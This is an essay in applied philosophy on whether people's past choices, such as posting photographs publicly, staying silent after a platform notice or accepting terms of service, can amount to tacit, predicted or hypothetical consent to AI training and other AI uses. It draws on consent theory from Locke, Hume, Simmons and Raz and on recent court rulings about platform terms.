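# When can consent to AI uses be presumed from people's past choices?

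## What consent does and how past choices might supply it

To presume consent is to treat a person as having agreed to something although she never expressly said yes. Political philosophers have long used the idea to explain how a state can have authority over citizens who signed nothing, and doctors rely on it when they give blood to an unconscious patient. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use records of what people post, click, buy and answer in public to train models, to learn what people want and to build software that acts for them. Much of this material comes from people who never gave express consent to these uses, meaning permission in words or by a recognised act of agreement such as signing. Whether their past choices can substitute for express consent depends on what consent is and what a past choice can show.

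### Consent as a normative power

Consent lets one person make another person's act permissible. *The Moral Magic of Consent* (Hurd 1996) supplied the examples that philosophers still repeat, in which consent turns a theft into a gift and a trespass into a dinner party. The guest may walk through the same door as the trespasser, and the only difference is that the host said yes. Philosophers call this a normative power, the ability to change what others may or must do by an act of one's own. Promising is another such power, but it binds the person who promises, while consent releases someone else from a duty.

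Not everything that changes what people have reason to do is an exercise of a normative power. *Do We Have Normative Powers?* (Chang 2020) gives two examples. A boulder falling onto a path gives a traveller a reason to swerve, and punching someone in the nose gives the puncher a reason to make amends, but neither reason arises from anyone's say-so. Similarly, a person who has put photographs online has changed the situation of everyone who can now see them, but it does not follow that she has permitted them to do anything in particular.

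An act can also be wrong even when the person affected has consented to it. In an example from Renzo's *Defective Normative Powers* (2022), a traveller desperate to catch a flight asks to borrow a car, and the owner agrees. The owner has waived a right, so the traveller no longer wrongs him simply by taking the car. Taking it might still be wrong overall if the trip is unimportant and the owner's family badly needs the car that week. Similarly, a use of someone's data could be objectionable on other grounds even if that person had agreed to it.

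Consent has this effect only if it is valid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives the three conditions now standard in medicine: the person must have the capacity to decide, have adequate information, and decide voluntarily. John Simmons, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (1998), would add that she must intend to consent and that what she consents to must be acceptable. Pressure most clearly invalidates consent when it amounts to coercion, which roughly means threatening her with a serious loss if she refuses, measured against what she has or ought to have.

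The information condition is harder to meet here. Nobody can know every relevant fact, and one common legal standard requires only the information that a reasonable person in the same position would find pertinent. But *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) observes that developers often cannot explain why a model produces a given output, and that there are too many possible outputs to disclose. Consent may still be valid despite these gaps. In medicine, a volunteer can validly consent to a trial whose side effects science has not yet discovered, although she does know that she is joining a trial.

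### A state of mind, a communication, or both

Philosophers disagree about what a person must do to consent. On the mental account, consent is an attitude. Hurd identifies it with an intention that the other person do the act, and Larry Alexander with a waiver of one's right to complain about it. Tom Dougherty objected that consent is like promising, which requires communication. In *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016) agree that promises require communication but deny that consent does. Renzo offers a case that supports their view. A parent watches on a security camera as an estranged son is about to take money from the parent's car. The parent cannot reach him and does not want him to become a thief, so the parent silently waives any claim that he leave the money alone. Renzo thinks that the son then does not steal, although he still wrongs his parent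 by trying to. He concedes that many readers will disagree.

On the communicative account, consent is behaviour that signals agreement to someone. Keiser (2022) notes in *The Case for Consent Pluralism* that few philosophers hold the pure form of this account, on which the signal is enough whatever the person privately thinks. Most who require communication hold a hybrid account, on which the person must have the relevant attitude and also express it, or at least try to. (Renzo calls this hybrid "the behavioural view", so the labels vary across the literature.) Victor Tadros gives one of the better arguments for it. He argues that someone who consents is trying to change how another person deliberates by lifting a constraint, and that she cannot coherently try to do this while keeping her consent secret. Keiser rejects the search for a single answer and argues that attitudes and signals can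 each create permissions, depending on the context.

*Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent* reproduces Raz's definition from *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). For Raz, a person consents by any behaviour, including an omission, that she undertakes with three beliefs: that it will change "the normative situation of another", that it will do so because she acts with that belief, and that observers will understand it as behaviour of this kind. Consenting need not be her purpose. In Raz's example, a park has a notice that everyone who enters must abide by certain rules. A visitor who goes in simply to enjoy herself still agrees to the rules, because she knows what going in means there. Raz's definition therefore allows consent without words, but only if the person held the three beliefs when she acted.

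Suppose a company has years of someone's posts and clicks and wants to know whether she consented to some use of them. If consent is an attitude, the record can be evidence of it, as a diary could be, even though she was addressing nobody in particular. If consent requires communication, even proof that she was content with the use would not show that she permitted it. The company would have to find some act by which she expressed consent to people who could understand it as consent.

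The mental account helps the company less than this suggests, because much depends on which attitude consent is. Keiser's illustration uses an undemanding one, merely not being opposed to the act, which a person who had never heard of the use would arguably satisfy. If consent instead means waiving a complaint, it is much harder to see how she could have waived one about something she had never conceived of. Renzo also holds that where the attitude exists but the other party acts without any sensitivity to it, the consent is "defective" and that party still owes something, such as an apology or an explanation. On his view, a company that copied a million people's work without considering what they wanted would owe something even to those who were privately delighted.

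### Three AI uses and one photo blog

Suppose a woman has kept a photo blog since 2012 that anyone can view without an account. She also rates other people's pictures, buys camera equipment online and has let a local newspaper reprint her photographs several times. She has never written about AI on the blog, and no developer has asked for her consent.

A developer may train a model on her photographs and captions by adjusting the model's internal numbers until it captures patterns in a very large body of examples. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports that the training data for its model Claude Opus 5 included more than ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and more than a billion images, including photographs. Some of this material came from crawlers, which are programs that copy public web pages.

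Preference learning uses her choices in another way, as evidence of what people want, so that an AI system can act on those wants. This evidence could include her ratings, her purchases, or her judgment of which of two chatbot answers was better. Anthropic lists preference data among its training material and says it may train on the chats of users who send feedback, for instance with a thumbs button, or who otherwise choose to allow it.

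An AI agent might act on a person's behalf by answering her mail, spending her money, or letting a newspaper reprint another photograph because she has agreed every time before. Her past choices then serve as the authority for a decision made in her name.

Her situation is close to a real one. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) reports interviews with people it calls reluctant data contributors. One of them, Maddie, described realising that everything she had published openly, including her research blogs, was now training data, and that she had had no say in it.

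### The argument from past choices

A defender of these uses who relies on what the woman has already done needs an argument along these lines:

1. She did X in public. (She posted the photographs, say.)
2. Doing X shows permission for the use.
3. So the use is allowed.

The conclusion follows only if the permission is valid, its scope (the actions, users, purposes and times it covers) extends to this use, and nothing else makes the use wrong. Premise 1 is rarely disputed. Premise 2 is unclear because "shows permission" can mean quite different things. The phrase "presumed consent" is ambiguous in the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it can mean that the patient presumably did agree or that she presumably would have.

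On the tacit reading, the blogger did permit developers to train on her photographs at some point since 2012, by publishing them or leaving them up. Tacit consent is actual consent, which a person gives by silence or conduct in a setting where people understand it to mean yes, as when a patient sees the needle and holds out her arm. If Raz is right, the blogger consented only if she believed that she was changing what developers may do. Technical work sometimes uses "consent" much more loosely. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), on image datasets that developers scrape from the web, counts data as consented to when the user retrieves it by the route that its owner or host proposes. That may be adequate for auditing a dataset, but it tests the copier's conduct, and a copier could pass even if the photographer had formed no view on training. Sabrina, another interviewee in *Secondary Stakeholders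 in AI*, said that nobody should take her continued work on a platform as consent. Her only way of refusing was to withdraw the work entirely.

Predicted consent uses a person's past choices to estimate how she would answer if someone asked her permission. The blogger has shared her pictures freely for fourteen years, so the claim is that she would very probably say yes. This does not imply that she has ever agreed to anything. Her generosity does not settle the prediction either, and the easy way to find out is to write to her. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) reports a survey in which 90% of the public and 64% of AI practitioners opposed letting companies train on copyrighted material without explicit consent. That should lower confidence in the prediction somewhat, although a person can object to training without consent and still consent when asked.

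On the hypothetical reading, the use is justified because she would have agreed under stated conditions, even though she did not actually agree. The conditions might be that someone had asked her in 2012, or that she had fully understood what training involves. Hypothetical consent is easily confused with predicted consent, since one would naturally use her record to estimate what she would have agreed to. But the justification depends on what she would in fact have agreed to, and the estimate can be wrong. A prediction also concerns the answer she would give with her existing knowledge and fears, whereas a hypothetical condition may assume that she knows more or reasons better. Simmons accepts hypothetical consent as a genuine justification by consent only where it concerns what real people would have agreed to had they been able, as with the unconscious patient. The blogger can be reached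 by email and can answer for herself. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, gives hypothetical consent a wider role, arguing that it can serve a person's interest in living by her own deep commitments (nonalienation), though not her interest in having the final say (sovereignty).

One can also reach the conclusion without premise 2, by claiming that the developer never needed her consent. Keiser mentions two ways this can be so. The act may wrong no one, as when a woman waters her own houseplants. Or an emergency may justify any wrong it does, as when she takes a neighbour's car without asking to drive a sick child to hospital. For the blogger, the claim would be either that training on a public photograph is like looking at it, which she has no right to forbid, or that the benefits of training are great enough to override her right. Legislatures make exemptions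 of this sort. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out a statutory list of data uses that need no consent, including medical emergencies and compliance with court orders. The list is closed, so a company that wants to train on old customer data beyond the original consent cannot rely on its legitimate interests instead.

Public defences of training tend to mix these claims. In June 2024 an interviewer asked Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, whether AI companies had stolen the world's intellectual property. He said no, because since the 1990s the "social contract" for content on the open web had been that it was "fair use" and anyone could copy it (SiliconANGLE, 2024). A social contract sounds like tacit consent, an understanding that people accept by posting. Fair use, in American copyright law, needs no permission from the copyright holder. If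 using the blogger's photographs is fair use, it doesn't matter whether she accepted any understanding, and if she did accept one, the developer doesn't need fair use as a moral defence.

The difference matters in practice once she writes to the developer to object. If she had tacitly consented, she may be able to withdraw that consent for the future. If the developer was relying on a forecast of her answer, the forecast was wrong. A claim about what she would have agreed to with better information can still be true after she refuses. Enoch describes a person who resists being held back from an unsafe bridge but would have agreed to be held back had she known the bridge's condition. If the developer never needed her consent, her letter may still give it a reason to leave her photographs out, but she can't veto their use.

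## When silence or conduct counts as tacit consent

The philosopher John Locke held that people are naturally free and that only a person's own consent can subject her to a government. Hardly anyone has expressly consented, so in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) he argued that people can consent tacitly, in effect just by being in a country's territory. On his view, anyone who owns land there tacitly consents to its government, and so does someone who lodges there for a week or is "barely travelling freely on the highway".

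Locke limited what tacit consent does. The obligation begins and ends with the enjoyment, so a landowner who sells his land may leave and join another country. A foreigner can live under a government all his life, and owe obedience to its laws, without becoming a member of that society. Only an express promise makes him a member, and Locke thought such a promise was permanent. Dietrich (2014), in *Consent as the Foundation of Political Authority*, points out that the argument depends on people being free to leave, because otherwise staying can't show acceptance. By leaving, they withdraw their consent.

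Hume made two objections in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) to treating residence in a country as consent to its government. First, a person can consent by staying only if he thinks the matter depends on his choice, and people born under an established government generally think they owe it allegiance from birth. Second, the choice must be real, and a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages is not free to leave. Hume compared him to a man carried aboard a ship asleep, who does not consent to the captain's rule by remaining aboard when he could leave only by leaping into the ocean and drowning.

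Hume called consent the best foundation a government could have, but denied that governments often have it. He thought tacit consent was most genuine when a foreigner who already knows a country's ruler and laws settles there. This settler knows there is a decision to make and makes it. Hume and Locke therefore disagree about what has to be in place before staying put, or saying nothing, counts as consent.

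### The boardroom

Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, starts with a case in which silence is clearly consent. At the end of a board meeting, the chairman announces that the next meeting, which everyone must attend, will be on Tuesday at eight instead of the usual Thursday time. He asks for objections, and nobody speaks. By staying silent, the members give him the right to move the meeting and take on an obligation to attend. On this view, "tacit" describes only how people express their consent and doesn't imply that it is weaker than express consent.

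Simmons lists five conditions for reading silence this way:

1. It is clear that the situation calls for consent or refusal, and the person knows this.
2. She has a definite and reasonable period in which to object, and knows how to do so.
3. She knows when that period ends.
4. The means of objecting are reasonable and reasonably easy.
5. Objecting would not have extremely damaging consequences for her.

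Unless a member knows that his consent is being sought and has a set period to object, with a clear end, his silence might mean only that he was asleep, did not know the procedure, or thought he still had time. The requirements that objecting be easy and not seriously harm the objector protect even a member who understands everything. If board tradition allowed a member to dissent only by turning a perfect back handspring, objecting would be too hard. If the chairman were also the local magistrate and always dismissed and imprisoned objectors, the consequences would be too harmful. Simmons also imagines a chairman who asks objectors to cut off an arm at the elbow, which would be both too hard and too harmful. Silence still counts if the member is merely nervous about speaking to the chairman or afraid that the chairman will refuse him a lift to the station. Simmons admits that the line is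 blurry, and that one could say a member silenced by terror did consent, though in a way that does not bind him. He prefers to say that there was no consent, and on either description the member owes nothing.

In this account tacit consent is always silence or inactivity. Simmons's later entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy also allows actions, which seems right, since people often treat walking through a gate as agreement. Puryear (2019), in *Consent by Residence*, suggests a better way to distinguish tacit consent. Signing a form has the standing purpose of giving consent, whereas entering a building can serve that purpose only in a particular setting, such as when there is a notice at the door. Simmons's conditions then need adapting to cover actions. The period for objecting is the time before the person acts, and she objects by not acting.

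### Signs of consent and acts that imply it

Simmons thinks Locke went wrong by confusing two kinds of act. A sign of consent is an act that, given the conventions of the setting, expresses an intention to consent. Other acts only "imply consent", as Simmons puts it, which is a confusing label because none of them is consent. Such an act may show that the person would have agreed if asked, which is only hypothetical consent. Or it may be an act that would be pointless unless she were ready to agree. Someone who argues at great length that only an idiot would refuse to consent to the government has committed himself to consenting when the time comes, since he would look foolish if he refused, but he has not yet consented.

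An act can also create the same obligation that consent would have created. Many writers think someone who joins a baseball game has to accept the umpire's decisions, although he never agreed to, because he is taking advantage of an arrangement that others keep up. Simmons puts Locke's traveller in this group. She benefits from the roads, the police and the rule of law, and perhaps she owes the government something in return. If she does, the reason is fairness or gratitude rather than consent, and anyone who thinks so has to argue for it on those grounds.

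People also mistake approval for consent. The political theorist John Plamenatz argued that anyone who takes part in a free election consents to the authority of whoever wins. Simmons replies that a vote is normally a sign of approval, and that the average voter probably doesn't intend to consent to anything. A person can also consent without approving. Simmons rejects the popular argument that residence could never amount to consent because spies and outlaws reside in countries whose governments they are working against, though he agrees that residence in existing states doesn't amount to consent. A spy could have consented insincerely, and that consent would bind him as an insincere promise would. Those who regard consent as a state of mind can accept most of this, since waiving a complaint about something is also different from approving of it.

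### Intention and the park

Besides the five conditions, Simmons requires that all consent be intentional, and he calls the contrary suggestion in Locke "a patent absurdity". Raz's example of a park with posted rules, which he used to show that consent need not be one's purpose, is a problem for this requirement. Suppose the visitor has read the notice. She can stand at the gate for as long as she likes, she can refuse by walking away, and if she refuses, she misses an afternoon in the park. All five conditions hold in their translated form, yet the rules would not bind her if consenting had to be among her aims.

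Puryear reports a real case of the same kind. A sign outside a port terminal in Barbados told visitors that entering counted as valid consent to screening or inspection. He read and understood the sign, then went in because he wanted to get to Bridgetown. If officers had then searched him, he could hardly have complained that he hadn't intended to be searched. In more recent work, Simmons requires only that the person intend to communicate consent. On this view, a man who intentionally tells the police that they may search his house has consented, even if he means to turn them away. Puryear replies that he didn't intend to communicate anything when he entered the terminal either.

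He seems to be right about this, but only if the requirement that consent be intentional means that consenting must be a goal. Puryear knew what entering the terminal meant there and went in anyway, so his consent was intentional if "intentional" covers whatever a person knowingly and willingly does.

Puryear goes further with a variation on a case from the philosopher Michael Huemer. A host announces that anyone who stays past ten o'clock agrees to a charge on their credit card for cleaning. One guest hears this and means to leave, but he becomes absorbed in a conversation and is still there at half past ten. Puryear thinks that the host may charge him, and concludes that people can consent by inaction without intending the inaction. Many readers will agree if the fee is small, but it is much less obvious that the host could charge him a thousand dollars.

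The party example also depends on the host owning the house, which is not among the five conditions. If another guest had made the announcement, nobody would owe that guest anything for staying. Similarly, the chairman can ask for objections to a new meeting time because arranging meetings is his job. If a caterer put the same proposal to the board, its silence would not count as consent. A person can make another's silence count as consent only if he has some standing to set the terms or the other person has accepted the arrangement. This is awkward for a defence of consent by residence, because the consent was supposed to explain the state's right to set terms for everyone in the territory.

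### How much a person has to know

A diner who orders a meal without mentioning payment has ordinarily agreed to pay. He knows how restaurants work, he can ask about prices, and he can leave before he orders. Puryear reports a harder case from Simmons's 1993 book, in which the diner does not realise that he is expected to pay. Simmons answers that the diner is still obligated to pay unless his mistake is excusable. This relaxes the awareness condition in the boardroom list, because a person can consent without knowing it if she should have known.

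In *Unintentional Consent* (2015), Edward describes a board member who stops listening well before the end of a meeting and daydreams. The chairman clearly makes an announcement and asks for objections, then takes the member's silence as agreement. It would be quite normal for a colleague to tell the daydreamer later that he had not objected and now had to come. If the colleague is right, the daydreamer consented without intending to and without the beliefs that Raz requires. Edward distinguishes this from signing a contract without reading the small print, where the person intentionally consents to a document that contains the unread terms.

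One reason to require intention is to protect people from taking on obligations unknowingly. Edward thinks we can protect them instead by requiring that a person be responsible for giving the sign of consent. The daydreamer meets this requirement, having been able to pay attention, but a member who had fainted would not.

An opponent can accept that the daydreamer must attend and still deny that he consented. Perhaps he has to go because he belongs to a board that settles its timetable this way, much as a baseball player has to accept the umpire's call. Edward's partial answer is that a member might expressly agree, on joining the board, that his future silence will count as consent whatever he intends, and it's hard to see why he couldn't. But his later silence would then get its force from his express consent, so this answer doesn't help with people who never joined anything. Edward also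 leaves room for the view that some obligations, such as a duty to obey the government, are too serious to arise from unintentional consent. Negligent inattention may be enough to move someone's meeting to Tuesday, but it seems sensible to require actual awareness when more important rights are at stake.

American courts are less demanding. *Personal Jurisdiction's Aberrant Theory of Consent* (2025) describes a doctrine under which a party who fails to object at the right time and in the right way can consent to a court's power without intending to or being informed. The party cannot withdraw that consent. A court may have good reasons for giving silence this effect, but the article argues that the doctrine clashes with what consent means elsewhere.

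Puryear's defence of consent by residence relies on the relaxed version of the awareness condition. He claims that people should realise they are consenting by staying in their country, whether or not most of them do. Educated adults understand that they submit to the local government's authority when they travel abroad, and they can easily conclude from this that they submit to their own government's authority by willingly remaining at home.

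This argument has two difficulties. First, a traveller certainly knows that the local police will enforce the local law against her, but knowing what others will do is different from agreeing to it. Someone who walks down a street known for its pickpockets does not agree to be robbed. Second, the argument treats residents as at fault for not knowing that staying counts as consent. The ignorant diner is at fault because restaurants have a well-established convention that he ought to have learned. If most residents do not regard staying as consent, as Puryear is willing to suppose for the sake of argument, it is doubtful that there is any convention for them to have missed. The sign in Barbados created a convention, but people who grow up in a country generally pass no such sign.

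Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, avoids some of this by reading Locke's tacit consent as a reasonable but rebuttable presumption that someone has actually consented. Locke's wording gives this reading some support, since he asks how far a person "shall be looked on to have consented". Using the highway would then be a reason to presume that a traveller has consented, until something shows that she has not. In the boardroom example, this usefully separates what the chairman may assume from what a member has done. The chairman may assume that everybody heard him, but a member whose hearing aid had failed can rebut that assumption. The same goes for failures of Simmons's other conditions.

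A presumption of consent is reasonable only if the behaviour is decent evidence of consent, and most people who drive to work are not expressing anything about the government. The presumption should also give way when the person denies having agreed. According to Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, Huemer likewise requires that explicit dissent block implicit consent. He also holds that an act indicates agreement only if the person thinks that not doing it would have left her out of the agreement. Locke's traveller fails that test, since the laws would apply to her even if she stayed at home. Davis accepts that Locke's theory, read this way, fails four commonly accepted criteria for a theory of political obligation, and takes that as a reason to weaken the criteria.

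### When refusing is hard or costly

Even a resident who knew that staying counted as consent might not be able to afford to leave. The best historical attempt to give residents a choice is in Plato's *Crito*, where Socrates imagines the laws of Athens reminding him that any adult Athenian who disliked the city's institutions could take his property and go. Simmons finds this much more plausible than Locke's claim that merely travelling on a highway gives tacit consent, because the Athenian has seen the laws at work and faces a choice about them.

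A modern state could formalise such a choice by giving each citizen, on reaching adulthood, a period in which to accept membership or emigrate. This would supply the two conditions missing now, a period for objecting and a clear end to it. None of the replies to Simmons gives a good reason to drop these conditions for consent by silence, since without them nobody can tell when a failure to object counts as consent. For conduct that continues over years, a deadline seems less important than being able to stop. Locke held roughly this view when he said that the obligation ends with the enjoyment.

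The philosopher Joseph Tussman argued that with a formal choice of this kind, staying would be consent however unpleasant emigration was, because an inconvenient alternative is still an alternative. Simmons disagrees because, although the state could pay the fares of the poor, most people value home, family and friends above everything else and cannot take these with them. He concludes that for most people, the losses from leaving may be great enough that no such procedure could turn residence into consent.

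Puryear answers with an example from Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. A man wakes in a locked room with someone he has been longing to see. He cannot leave, but he doesn't want to, so he stays willingly. Only a person who stays *because* she has no alternative stays involuntarily. Puryear thinks the great majority of people in the United States want to live there. He estimates that "probably less than ten percent" would leave if they could, but cites no survey. He grants that this minority has not consented by living there. So on both his view and Simmons's, a resident who would emigrate if someone paid her fare has not consented.

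The remaining case is the resident who cannot leave and is happy where she is. Puryear has a good argument that she stays voluntarily, but tacit consent also requires that her staying express agreement to some terms. Suppose the owner of the locked room tells the man that by remaining he agrees to pay rent. The man is delighted with the company but objects to the rent. He will be in the room whatever he thinks of the terms, so the owner cannot infer from his presence that he agrees. In Barbados, by contrast, Puryear could have turned back at the terminal door, so the officers could take his going in as agreement. The ease condition therefore still applies, because others cannot tell a person's agreement from her mere presence unless she has a usable way to refuse.

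The cost condition is more vulnerable, because Hume himself provides grounds for an objection. Class notes from Pomona College compare his ship example with a case from his *Treatise of Human Nature*, in which a dangerously wounded man promises a surgeon a fee to cure him. Hume thought that the man must pay, although refusing might have killed him, but that someone who promises money to a robber need not. So a terrible alternative does not always cancel an agreement. The difference may be partly that the robber creates the danger he profits from, as does the chairman who imprisons objectors, while the surgeon does not. But the patient also agreed explicitly. If the surgeon had announced that he would take the man's house unless he objected, and the man had stayed silent, it would be very hard to tell whether he had agreed or was afraid of being left to die.

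The cost condition holds for silence and conduct, even though it is too strict for express agreements. Hume's peasant can't easily leave his country, though his prince may have done nothing to make leaving hard. Staying still isn't a sign of the peasant's consent, because he would stay whatever he thought of the prince.

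## Whether posting in public is tacit consent to AI training

Anyone who thinks that the photo blogger tacitly consented to training needs more than the fact that her pictures were public. Spelled out, the argument goes something like this:

1. She posted the photographs where anyone could see them, or left them up.
2. People in that setting understood posting, or leaving posts up, to mean that developers could train models on them.
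3. She knew this, or was at fault for not knowing it.
4. She could have refused in time, easily and without a very large loss.
5. Whoever treats her conduct as an answer had the standing to do so.
6. So she permitted the training.

Premises 2 to 4 adapt Simmons's conditions, and premise 5 adds the point about standing that distinguished the chairman from the caterer. Whether these premises are true depends mostly on when she posted and what she had heard by then.

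### Posting in 2012

Suppose she uploaded everything in 2012, before anyone had mentioned AI to her. Researchers were already training image classifiers on photographs from the web, but ordinary bloggers had no reason to know it, and no convention treated posting a picture as permission for that use. In *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, an analysis of how American copyright law applies to generative AI, Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) point out that training did not exist as a use when people first put much of today's training data online. They compare training to Google's book-scanning project. Most of the books came out before scanning existed, so it is hard to say that their authors consented to scanning by publishing.

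Premise 2 therefore fails, and premises 3 and 4 fail with it. Unlike the diner who doesn't realise that restaurants charge, the poster had no settled convention to learn. She also could not have objected by a deadline, because nobody had made a proposal.

The blogger did accept some copying when she posted her photographs. A browser has to copy a photograph to display it, and someone who wants visitors presumably wants search engines to list the page. A defender might say she also accepted, more generally, that people will do what they like with whatever is public. But Lee and colleagues treat it as settled law that putting a photograph online does not by itself permit others to print it in a news article. The blogger and her local newspaper seem to have thought the same, since she agreed to each reprint separately, which would have been pointless if posting a picture already let anyone use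 it for anything.

### Keeping the posts up after a notice in 2024

Suppose that in 2024 the company hosting her blog emailed her to say that in six weeks it would make her photographs available for AI training unless she objected or took them down. This would fix much of what is wrong with the argument for tacit consent. The email gives her a question to answer, a way to answer it and a deadline, and the host, which runs the service, has some standing to ask. If she reads the email, understands it and doesn't mind enough to act, she is in much the same position as the board member who hears the chairman and stays silent. Her consent would cover training from then on, but it could not cover a model that someone had trained on the same pictures in 2022.

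She may never read the email, though. Photobucket had this problem with its photo-storage service, which most of its users had stopped using years earlier. According to *Photobucket's Attempted TOS Amendment Mostly Fails*, on Eric Goldman's blog, the company emailed its old users in 2024 to ask whether to keep or delete their accounts. Every link in the email, even the one for deleting the account, led to new terms that let the company derive biometric information from the photographs for AI purposes. Users had 45 days to opt out. Former users sued, alleging that the company had trained AI systems on more than 13 billion photographs, some uploaded as early as a decade before AI became mainstream, according to Bloomberg Law's *Photobucket Sued for Training AI With Photos Without Consent* (2024). Photobucket says it never went ahead with the AI option.

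In March 2026 a federal court in Colorado decided which of the plaintiffs had accepted the new terms. The immediate dispute was over a clause sending their claims to private arbitration, and the court did not decide whether anyone had consented to AI use. But it had to decide whether people who had done nothing for years had accepted the terms. One plaintiff, Pierce, had not logged in since 2014, when the terms counted "continued use" as acceptance of any changes. The court held that a reasonable person would not think he was still using the service merely because he had never removed his photographs.

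Another plaintiff, Ms Hughes, lost, although she had last logged in no later than 2011. Photobucket's 2006 terms had advised users to check its website periodically for changes, and she had not opted out within the 45 days. Bloomberg Law's *Photobucket Can Arbitrate Some Claims in Biometric-Privacy Suit* (2026) attributes the result to constructive notice, meaning that the law treated her as knowing that the company could impose new terms. Eric Goldman's blog calls the result "wild" and finds no persuasive difference between her and Pierce.

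The one difference that might matter morally is that Ms Hughes admitted receiving the emails, though she had paid them no attention. That makes her a little like the board member who daydreams through the chairman's announcement, except that he knew he was in a meeting where decisions were being made, and she had left thirteen years before. She was advised in 2006 to keep checking a website, but that is a poor basis for blaming her in 2024.

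In *Rickes v. Thermo Fisher Scientific, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the western United States, held that a worker had not accepted an arbitration agreement by staying in his job. His employer had emailed him about the agreement four times and given him 45 days to opt out, but its records did not show that he had opened any of the emails. The court reasoned that under California law "silence alone does not constitute assent".

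In *Ireland-Gordy v. Tile, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result. Tile, which makes tracking devices, had emailed its customers that anyone who used its app after a certain date would be agreeing to new terms. One customer found the email in her spam folder some weeks after that date, and another said she never knew Tile had sent it. Both had since opened the app, and the court held that by doing so they had agreed to the terms. Neither decision is binding precedent, and they are legally consistent, since the app users did something and the employee only kept working.

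The distinction is less convincing as an account of consent. Opening an app expresses agreement to new terms only if the person connects the two, and a customer who never saw the email had no more reason to do so than the employee did. The customer had also downloaded the app to search for a tracker that she believed a stalker was using. She would surely have done that whatever the terms were, so downloading it is very weak evidence that she accepted them.

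Even a blogger who reads the notice may lose a lot by refusing. Olshan's *Colorado Federal Court Allows Privacy and AI Training Claims to Proceed* describes a complaint that Photobucket's users could either allow AI training or have their photographs deleted. Someone who has no other copies and can't download them first could lose years of family pictures, so her silence would show very little about whether she consents. If the blogger has the originals on a hard drive, she loses her web address and the links other people have made to it, which is a nuisance but probably not the extremely damaging consequence that Simmons had in mind. The host could reply that it owes nobody free storage, but it is taking storage away from users for refusing something unrelated to storage. If it wanted to know what its users thought, it could have let them refuse and keep their accounts.

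### Posting in 2026 under terms that mention training

The argument is strongest if the blogger joins a platform in 2026 whose terms state that posts are used to train models. X (formerly Twitter) is an example. ConductAtlas reproduces a clause from its terms in which users license the company, without payment, to train AI models on their posts and to pass the posts to other companies. If she reads this and then uploads a photograph, premises 2 to 5 seem to hold for X. She knows what uploading means there, she can refuse by not uploading, and she chooses again with each picture. Disliking the clause doesn't seem to change this, since a visitor who walks into Raz's park after reading the rules may dislike them too.

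Someone who joined a platform ten years ago is in a harder position than a newcomer. *Training AI on User-Generated Content*, a note in the Texas Law Review, argues that platforms added training to their terms without giving users anything more in return, so long-standing users must grant the licence or leave. A photographer who has spent a decade building an audience loses far more by leaving than a newcomer loses by not joining. *Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web* reports that a significant number of users moved from X to Bluesky, a rival network, because they objected to training. Others stay unwillingly, at least for a time. A Boston University thesis, *How do terms of service influence social media users dynamics (2026)*, found that after X enabled training by default, engagement declined and more users intended to move elsewhere.

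A long-standing user who knows about the clause allowing AI training and keeps posting has probably consented to training on her new posts, unless leaving would mean losing something like her livelihood.

For the posts she put up before the clause existed, she is back in the position of the blogger who received the 2024 notice.

Her consent also covers only the platform and those it deals with. Bluesky does not train models on its users' posts, but Daniel van Strien, who worked at the AI company Hugging Face, turned a million of them into a public dataset for training. After an outcry he removed it and apologised for violating "principles of transparency and consent". Nothing users had agreed to with Bluesky gave him their consent. Lee and colleagues cite a similar court ruling that the licence a photographer gave Twitter by uploading his pictures did not extend to publishers who took them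 from the site. Most people who post openly in 2026 probably expect outsiders to scrape their work, but that does not mean they agree to it.

An uploader's consent does not extend to the other people in the photographs. Ms Hughes had uploaded pictures of a Mr Hughes, who had no Photobucket account, and the Colorado court held that the arbitration clause did not bind him. Likewise, when a friend posts a picture of the blogger, the upload can't supply her consent, whatever the terms. She has not agreed to anything, nobody has asked her, so her silence is not an answer, and she may not know that the picture exists.

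### Terms that people could have read

We have assumed so far that the 2026 blogger read the terms, but most people don't. If she clicked "I agree" without reading them, the click shows that she wanted the service and probably that she knew it came with terms, but not that she knew about training.

American courts generally don't require users to have read the terms, as long as the notice and the act of agreement are clear. Fenwick's *Ninth Circuit Reinforces Stricter Standards for Online User Agreements* describes two decisions from 2025 in which sign-up pages failed to bind users because one or the other was unclear. Orrick (2026) reports a ruling that a link in bold blue type was conspicuous enough, and that it didn't matter that the plaintiff couldn't remember agreeing. The legal test that the Ninth Circuit applied to Tile's customers is very close to Raz's definition of consent. Under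 the test, conduct counts as assent only if the person means to engage in it and "knows or has reason to know" that the other party may infer assent. Raz's definition is stricter because it requires the person to actually believe this, not just have reason to.

This gives defenders of terms of service a good argument. An adult who agrees to a document without reading it has decided to accept what it contains, much as Edward held about small print, and the other party should be able to rely on her word. Without a rule like this, people could escape any contract by choosing not to read it.

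The appeal to reliance is weaker for a platform than for the chairman, who may assume that the members heard him. A company that knows hardly anybody reads its terms can't sincerely infer from a click that a user has agreed to the training clause. The Ninth Circuit acknowledged that there is "very little empirical evidence" about what internet users expect, so it focused on how providers design their notices. This approach may be a fair way to decide who should bear the risk of unread terms, but it can bind someone who never agreed, as the rules of baseball may bind a player.

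A more modest version of the defence still holds, which is that by clicking, people consent to the kind of terms they could reasonably expect from such a service. A photo-sharing site needs permission to store and display photographs, so nobody can claim to be surprised by a term that grants it. A clause allowing AI training would have been surprising in 2012 and is much less surprising in 2026, at least on a large social network. It is still a significant permission to leave in the small print, and a platform could easily put it on the sign-up page.

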